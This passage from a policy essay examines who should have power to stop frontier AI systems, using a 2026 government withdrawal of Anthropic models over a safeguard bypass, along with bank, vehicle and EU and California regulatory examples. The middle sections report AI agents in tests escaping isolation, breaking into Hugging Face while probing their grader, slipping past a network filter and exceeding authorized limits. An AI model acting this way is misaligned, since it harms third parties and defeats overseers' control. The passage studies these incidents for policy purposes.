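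Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

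The government and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Digital Today relays a Politico report that officials waited about an hour and a quarter to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and then held three calls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says its executives were in touch within 15 minutes.

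The models were still running when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the rule covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

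The letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave a more detailed defense, claiming that the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. Sacks also alleged that Amodei had said the bypass posed no serious risk, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

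In its statement that night, Anthropic objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release.

Talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Ten days later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 approved US companies and agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The department wrote in a letter that the company had made significant progress and committed to work on protocols for future releases (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the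 controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had tested the bypass on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to an older model. The company admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

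Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, and to report serious bypasses. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that nobody had explained which changes or assurances led officials to relent. The government could still stop the models again, because Lutnick reserved the right, in a final letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, to reimpose a license if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

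### Readiness to stop, false alarm or politics

The speed of the order suggests that officials had a low threshold for shutdown. The models became unavailable only about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, and officials acted without proof that anyone had been hurt. Anthropic had the same report and left the models on. On this reading, the June case is what the theory predicts, because the developer, not the outside body, bore the entire loss of revenue.

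Fable was also unusually easy to withdraw. It had been on sale for three days, so few firms could have rebuilt their work around it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. If a shutdown at that stage did society 0.2 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for ordering it would be about 0.2%. Foreign governments and companies that had been using the Mythos line to secure their systems did lose something they relied on. But the government would have faced far more opposition to removing a model that hospitals had used for a year.

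Officials may have been more attached to the model than they seemed. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it before its release. If so, the administration reversed its own informal approval within three days, much faster than the FAA did with the 737 MAX. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said Anthropic had known a bypass was possible and had gone ahead anyway, so officials could blame the company for the release.

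Most of the technical evidence now points to a false alarm. If eight other models can produce the same exploit, as Anthropic's retests suggest, then r, the share of the harm that would happen anyway, is close to 1. Switching Fable off would then prevent almost none of the harm from this bypass, while users would still lose everything else that Fable does better than older models. With B at 1, H at 99 and r at 0.99, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50%, so a 2% or even a 20% probability of danger would not justify the order. Officials seem to have believed that the bypass gave access to abilities no other model had. An official told Axios that rival models did not match Mythos, which would put r near zero and the threshold near 1%.

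The retests come from a company with billions of dollars at stake. The best outside check is a review by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised the US government. She concluded that the technique was ordinary defensive work, that it did not unlock Mythos's most powerful abilities, and that any attempt to fix it would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic had asked her to look at the report, so she is not fully independent, but she published her reasoning in detail. About 100 security professionals later signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Some of them worked at Google, which owns part of Anthropic.

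Fox Business, citing officials, reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The government has published no technical evidence for this account. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, examined the old and new safeguards and found both sets extraordinarily strong. If the institute confirmed this publicly, it would damage the government's case, but the claim comes only from Anthropic.

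A shutdown can be the right decision even if it turns out to have been unnecessary, as most shutdowns at a 2% probability of danger will. Officials did not have Anthropic's full retests on 12 June, and a few days offline while experts checked the report might have been reasonable. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thinks there was no real bypass and that the dispute was "about as stupid as it could have been", but also that Anthropic should have taken Fable down and that the White House needs the power to demand it. The case for a longer suspension is weaker, because the technical argument against the order had been public since the first weekend, yet the public version did not return for nearly three weeks.

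We have good reason to suspect that politics influenced the June order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using them and calling the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Officials complained to Axios about Anthropic's attitude and about Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", and one source suggested that a change of attitude might settle the matter. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, CyberScoop reported.

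Other facts are consistent with a real security concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off that customer when asked. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that officials never raised Chinese access when discussing Fable, so the suspected link may have made them distrust Anthropic without being the reason they gave.

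The administration also intervened with OpenAI, whose chief executive was on much better terms with the president. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, under protest. The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, which received a letter threatening prosecution. But OpenAI complied with its request, and officials say Anthropic had already turned one down. Hostility toward Anthropic probably affected how the government treated the company more than whether the government was worried.

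The order was probably a sincere response to a weak report, and bad relations probably made it harsher and longer than necessary. The case still shows that an outside body can stop a product its developer wanted to keep selling. No independent safety regulator was involved, though, so it doesn't show how one would decide.

Lutnick is a member of the president's cabinet, and the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Donald Trump approved the decision. The Commerce Department used a kind of private letter it had previously sent to chip companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such a letter needed no formal agreement from other departments, although ordinary license applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.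 S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order rested on a phone call and said it reflected the government's own evaluation of the risk, but he has not published that evaluation.

Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible but the facts unclear, and notes that using a model over the internet may not count as an export at all. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the letter targeted the models themselves rather than particular dangerous outputs, which would have been easier to fit into export law. Anthropic never tested these arguments in court. It had confidentially filed for its stock market listing, and Bove suggests that open conflict with the administration could have hindered the listing.

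### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month after the Fable order, AI agents did real damage to another company, and no government is publicly known to have ordered a stop. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, set up a message board and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems. An investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, which Perez cites, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program grading them worked.

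Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack with its own security team and software, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents several days later, even though it had every record of the test. This counts against the assumption that a developer will see a danger first. It doesn't show that OpenAI was reluctant to stop its agents, because it hadn't yet noticed what they were doing.

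OpenAI did act once it knew. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares some of its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, to selected customers. OpenAI had classed the model as a critical cybersecurity risk, the highest level in its safety framework, and limited who could use its full hacking abilities.

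Later that month OpenAI paused again. Press Trust of India, citing the company's report, attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said the pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models, although the press described it as a pause in training. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

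In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. In August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The US government had previously pulled Mythos 5 over a bypass that has not been shown to have harmed anyone, but it is not known to have ordered any action in response to the break-ins.

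Politics may explain part of this contrast, but the law and the circumstances explain more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so there was no product to withdraw, and the attack was over before anyone identified its source. Export controls govern who may receive a technology and have little to do with what a company's agents do in its own tests. Perez points out that neither the June withdrawal nor the end of the July attack relied on a law written for stopping AI. OpenAI had also begun its own pauses, so officials had less to gain by ordering them.

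The public record may also be incomplete. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic privately and never published it. Just Security noted at the time that the government had not released the order or its legal basis. People learned of it because two popular models became unavailable. A similar letter about an internal model, or one that OpenAI had not yet released, might leave no public trace. There is no public sign of a stop order against a frontier developer in the last three months of 2026, but the government could have issued one privately.

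### Which stops cost money

OpenAI's pauses delayed its work but do not seem to have affected its paid products. Its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, which would be surprising if its main models had been offline. Anthropic's summer pauses likewise affected tests and training. Both companies gave up future income through these delays, and OpenAI may have given up a good deal of it with GPT-6.1 Astra. But neither voluntarily withdrew a model that customers were paying for and could not replace with an equivalent.

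The closest exception is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. It made the model flatter users and agree with harmful ideas in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI reversed it within days. The reversal cost little because OpenAI restored the previous version and lost no sales.

Governments have stopped AI products that were earning money. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, although some Italian users had paid subscriptions. The authority had a statutory process, but it was concerned about privacy and children's access, not catastrophic danger. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, whose driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers.

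| What stopped | Who decided | Already earning revenue? | Safety regulator with a statutory process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft | No | No |
| Uber's self-driving tests, 2018 | Uber | No | No |
| Pony.ai's driverless tests, 2021 | California's vehicle agency | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | Yes | Statutory process, but for privacy |
| Cruise's driverless taxis, 2023 | California's vehicle agency | Yes | Yes |
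| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | Yes, but the old version replaced it | No |
| GPT-5.6, delayed in June 2026 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | No | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Yes, for three days | No |
| Training and tests, summer and autumn 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | No | No |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the table can't give rates, and neither can the incident database. Revenue may have made developers reluctant to stop their systems, but their column could look the same if careful companies found most dangers in testing, before there was any revenue to lose. Merck shows that a firm can give up a product worth billions, although it had clear trial results by then and reason to fear lawsuits if it ignored them. No frontier developer has yet faced a comparable choice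 in public.

The two orders that removed a frontier developer's product came from an export control office and a privacy authority. Agencies with a statutory duty to keep people safe have stopped cars and aircraft, but none has yet ruled on a frontier model, so evidence about how such an agency would behave has to come from other industries.

Cruise is probably the closest of these cases. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet while trying to pull over. Cruise kept its taxis running for three weeks. The state agency said Cruise did not at first show officials the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the agency suspended Cruise's permits, which took away its largest market, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars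 in every other city. Cruise knew about the dragging from the start and could have stopped at any time, but the regulator acted first, with less information.

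## Rules that change how each body leans

In October 2023, either Cruise or California's vehicle agency could have taken the driverless taxis off the road. Once the agency had suspended the permits, Cruise needed the agency's consent to restart in the state. A law on frontier AI could similarly let either the developer or the regulator stop a system, and require both to agree before it runs again. This rule wouldn't change either body's bias, but a developer reluctant to shut a system down could no longer keep it running alone. Other rules act on the bias directly, by fixing in advance when a body must act or by changing what its officials stand to lose.

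### Either may stop, both must agree to restart

Suppose the developer would fail to stop 50% of dangerous systems and the regulator 40%. If their errors are independent, 20% of dangerous systems (0.5 × 0.4) get past both. But if the regulator misses only systems that the developer also misses, 40% get past both, and the developer stops no dangerous system that the regulator would have let through.

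When either body can shut down a system, more safe systems are stopped than either body would stop alone. If the developer stops 5% of safe systems and the regulator independently stops 10%, together they stop 1 − (0.95 × 0.9), or 14.5%. The table below applies these rates to 100 systems, two of them dangerous, and counts a false shutdown as a loss of 1 unit and a failure to stop a dangerous system as a loss of 99.

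| Who can stop the system | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems stopped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 50% | 5% | 103.9 |
| Regulator only | 40% | 10% | 89.0 |
| Either, independent errors | 20% | 14.5% | 53.8 |
| Either, some dangers hidden from both | 33% | 14.5% | 79.3 |
| Either, misses overlap completely | 40% | 14.5% | 93.4 |

With independent errors, letting either body stop the system cuts the loss by about 40% compared with the regulator alone. With complete overlap, this rule does slightly worse than the regulator alone, because the developer adds only false alarms.

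Errors overlap mainly because both bodies rely on the same evidence. The developer's testers choose the trials and write the report, their managers read it, and the regulator then reads a copy. If nobody ran the trials in which the system copied passwords, neither body can react to them. The 33% in the table assumes that 30 of every 100 dangerous systems leave no trace in the test record, so both bodies miss them. The developer must miss another 20 to reach its overall 50%, and the regulator must miss another 10 to reach its own overall rate. If those additional errors are independent, both bodies miss about 3 of the same systems, which brings the total to 33.

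European officials have already run into this problem. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said her staff received incident reports from the developers but lacked an overall picture. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

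An evaluator who tests the system separately and reports directly to the regulator would reduce the overlap between the dangerous systems the developer misses and those the regulator misses. If only 10% of dangerous systems left no trace, and both bodies handled the visible ones as before, both would miss about 14% of dangerous systems instead of 33%, although neither had become more willing to act.

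Each body may also become less careful because it expects the other to catch mistakes. Suppose the developer's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and the regulator's from 40% to 60%. Even if their errors were independent, together they would miss 42% of mistakes, more than the 40% the regulator originally missed alone.

Requiring both the regulator and the developer to agree to a restart protects against a developer that stops a system under pressure and quietly turns it back on a week later. Few existing rules cover restarts, and only seven of the forty laws and other documents that Perez examined contain any binding requirement to stop.

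The restart rule is meant to prevent hasty restarts, but it could also prevent some voluntary pauses, because a developer gives up control of its product the moment it pauses. The illustrative developer bears a loss of 0.6 units from a false shutdown and 2.97 from a missed one. If it expects a slow regulator to double the length of any pause, the 0.6 becomes 1.2 and its shutdown threshold rises from 17% to about 29%. The law could reduce this effect by letting a developer end a short voluntary pause without the regulator's consent, provided it had reported the cause. For longer pauses, the law could set a date by which the regulator must either consent or explain its refusal.

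### Triggers fixed in advance

After the savings-and-loan crisis, Congress tried to make forbearance harder. A 1991 law created prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five groups by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. A bank that falls below the required level must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and it faces limits on growth and dividends that tighten as its capital falls. Once a bank's tangible equity is down to 2% of its assets, regulators have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless they document why another course would better protect the fund.

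These rules affect several of the regulator's motives. An official who closes a bank at the 2% line can tell its customers that the law left little choice. An official who wants to wait must give a written reason, which makes later blame more likely. The law also requires an inspector general to review failures that cost the fund a lot of money, so somebody will trace the loss to the supervisors. And closing a bank while it still has some capital gives its owners less chance to gamble with depositors' money.

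The evidence on whether the system worked is mixed. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital ratios after the law without taking on more credit risk to compensate. But banks were also very profitable in the early 1990s, and new international capital standards arrived at about the same time, so the triggers may explain only part of the change.

The financial crisis was a harder test. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that more than 300 banks had failed at a cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. It concluded that the triggers came too late, because a bank's capital usually falls only after its loans have gone bad. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White later estimated that delays in closing failed banks accounted for up to $18.5 billion of the roughly $50 billion that the closures cost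 between 2007 and 2014. Their estimate depends on when they think each bank should have closed, which is easier to judge in hindsight.

The law limited regulators' freedom to ignore a low capital ratio, but it left room for forbearance, because banks could be slow to recognize their losses and examiners could be slow to make them do so. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized until it collapsed in March 2023, because its official ratios left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds.

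A trigger for frontier AI would have to use something less precise than a capital ratio. For example, a test might fail 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If 2% of systems are dangerous, a system that fails has about a 14% probability of being dangerous, and one that passes has about a 0.5% probability. If the threshold for stopping a system is a 1% probability of danger, the regulator should stop every system that fails and none that passes. But if 5% of systems are dangerous, one that passes still has a 1.2% probability of being dangerous, so the regulator should stop it too. A trigger should therefore require officials to act when a system fails but still allow them to act when it passes.

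Developers would also train their systems with the test in mind. A system could learn to pass while remaining dangerous, just as a bank could keep its capital ratio up by recognizing losses late. Keeping the tests secret or changing them often would help, but a developer could then fairly complain that it didn't know what standard it had to meet.

Still, a developer could not withdraw a legal trigger by itself, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

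### Waiting periods, terms and published reasons

A waiting period bars officials from joining a firm they regulated for some time after they leave office. For a year after leaving their agency, for example, senior US bank examiners may not take pay from a bank they recently oversaw. In the earlier example, the prospect of an industry job raised an official's threshold from 1% to 2%. If a waiting period halved the value of that prospect, the threshold would fall to about 1.5%.

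The evidence on the revolving door gives reasons both for and against barring officials from joining AI developers for a time after they leave. Patent examiners favored future employers, while some securities lawyers seem to have been tougher before leaving. A ban also makes recruitment harder, and it would be especially severe in AI, where a specialist barred from every frontier developer would have few comparable jobs. Paying officials while they wait would reduce the problem cheaply. Fifty officials on $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, about a tenth of Anthropic's daily revenue in its latest quarter.

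But a waiting period has little effect on an official who would lose almost nothing in a disaster. If that official bears only 0.5 units of the harm, even removing all hope of a job lowers the threshold only from about 29% to 17%.

Fixed terms protect officials from a different pressure, the threat of dismissal. A regulator whom a president can dismiss at will may hesitate to stop a favored company's system, or may stop a disfavored one to please the president. A long term also delays the search for the next job, which fits Leaver's finding that utility commissioners with longer terms reviewed prices more often when costs fell. However, the longer officials stay, the more of their own past approvals they have to defend. A single nonrenewable term, with a separate panel to review old approvals, might limit both problems.

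Fixed terms also make it harder for voters to remove a bad regulator, and American law limits such terms. In 2020, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Publishing reasons takes fewer resources. It matters most when a regulator decides not to stop a system after a serious warning, because otherwise the public may never learn of the decision. In the example about blame, raising the chance that people hold the regulator responsible for a disaster from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered its threshold for stopping the system from 9% to 2.4%. Publishing the decision could have roughly that effect. It would also force a regulator that acts for political reasons to give a technical reason, which outside experts could then examine.

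Publishing some reasons would reveal how to misuse the system, so officials would have to withhold details for a time. They should be able to issue an emergency order first and explain it within days. A duty to explain every decision to wait could make officials too quick to stop systems that few people use, because they would expect little protest.

### Paying for a wrongful shutdown

Some proposals would let a developer claim compensation if a shutdown proves wrongful. The threat of paying could deter careless or vindictive orders.

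Compensating developers could also deter needed shutdowns. Suppose an official starts with the correct threshold of 1%, because they feel a loss of 0.1 units from a false shutdown and 9.9 from a missed one. If compensation comes out of the agency's budget and adds 0.5 units to the loss from a false shutdown, the threshold rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 9.9), or about 5.7%. If the national treasury pays and the added loss is only 0.05 units, the threshold is about 1.5%. Who pays may therefore matter more than how much the developer receives.

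The definition of "wrongful" matters even more. If "wrongful" meant only that the system turned out to be safe, and each developer received a month of Anthropic's recent income, the government would pay about $540 billion for a hundred correct orders, each issued at a 2% probability of danger. A workable rule would have to limit compensation to orders that were unreasonable given the evidence available when they were issued.

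American law already makes such claims difficult. In March 1989, after an anonymous threat, the FDA found cyanide in two grapes from Chile and kept Chilean fruit out of the country for several days. Growers and importers lost large sums and sued. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected their claims, because the government is generally immune from lawsuits over officials' policy judgments. That immunity let the FDA act on evidence from two grapes without having to compensate the growers for their losses.

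Compensation might also make developers more cooperative. If it covered half of the illustrative developer's loss, the developer's threshold would fall from 17% to about 9%. The US government pays poultry farmers for birds it destroys to contain bird flu but not for birds that have already died of it, which gives farmers a reason to report an outbreak early. An AI scheme could similarly pay only developers that promptly reported the danger. The scheme would need a limit, because a company with an unpopular model might otherwise welcome a shutdown at public expense.

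### How Europe and California divide the decision

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", a wording that leaves the shutdown threshold almost entirely to officials.

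The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This allows a proportionate response, but it also gives officials a reason to defend their earlier approval. If a filter they accepted in March fails in June, recalling the model means admitting they misjudged the filter.

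The fine puts little pressure on a fast-growing company because the maximum depends on the previous year's sales. Anthropic's sales were $4.59 billion in 2025, so the most it could have owed in 2026 was about $138 million, less than a day's recent sales. Complying with a European recall would cost it only its European sales, but even if those were a fifth of the total, the fine would equal less than four days of them. In 2027 the maximum will be roughly ten times as high.

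It is less clear whether the Commission can act before it finishes investigating. A draft of its procedural rules would have allowed urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, objected that the AI Act gave no such power over models, that developers would have no right to be heard, and that a stop could disrupt many products built on a model. The final rules took effect on 10 August, and the summary of them in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* does not mention interim measures. The preamble to the final rules does let the Commission request measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine.

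So far the Commission has only requested information. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins, but that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked for more in November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

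Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers those incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. Europe has fewer frontier AI jobs to protect than California, but a trade dispute could make its officials just as reluctant to shut a system down.

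An open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* raises the problem of shared evidence. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, note that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to be ready to go as far as removing a model from the market.

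A California state report published in November 2026 proposes requiring the developer to contain a danger first and letting officials step in only if it can't or won't, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent bodies would check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The deadline for reporting a serious incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.

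Letting the developer go first makes sense when it knows the system best and can act within minutes. But then the body with the 17% threshold decides first, and officials may lose hours establishing that it has refused. The short reporting deadline helps only if the developer recognizes the incident. OpenAI, for example, took several days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that a state order would take effect at once and stay in force during court review unless a judge temporarily suspended it. The drug Makena stayed on sale for two and a half years while its maker contested its withdrawal, but under California's plan the AI system would be off during the dispute, so delay would no longer favor the developer. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat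 and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order, which would help establish whether the shutdown was justified.

The standard of proof could cancel much of this. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the system. If a court read "imminent catastrophic threat" to mean that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the state could not stop a system with a 10% chance of being dangerous, even if society's threshold was 1%. The loss-of-control test might still allow it, since evidence of a 10% risk can be compelling. A strict standard protects developers from orders as poorly supported as the one in June 2026, but it also forces unbiased officials to act as if they were biased toward keeping the system running.

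None of this is law yet. CalMatters, a California news organization, reports that legislators could propose bills starting 7 December 2026 and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes independent testing at every stage of training and use.

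Independent evaluators could make the two bodies' errors overlap less, but they have incentives too. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them. The state report suggests that officials could assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Evaluators would also have to give the state their unredacted findings.

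In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. These evaluators could see failed trials that never reach a formal report, but working among the developer's staff every day might lead them to share the staff's outlook, as is said to happen to bank and securities regulators. Perez points out that the proposals concern the pace of development and do not settle who may stop a system already in use. Evaluators who can warn only the company do not add a second decider, but requiring them to warn a regulator too would give that second decider its own evidence.
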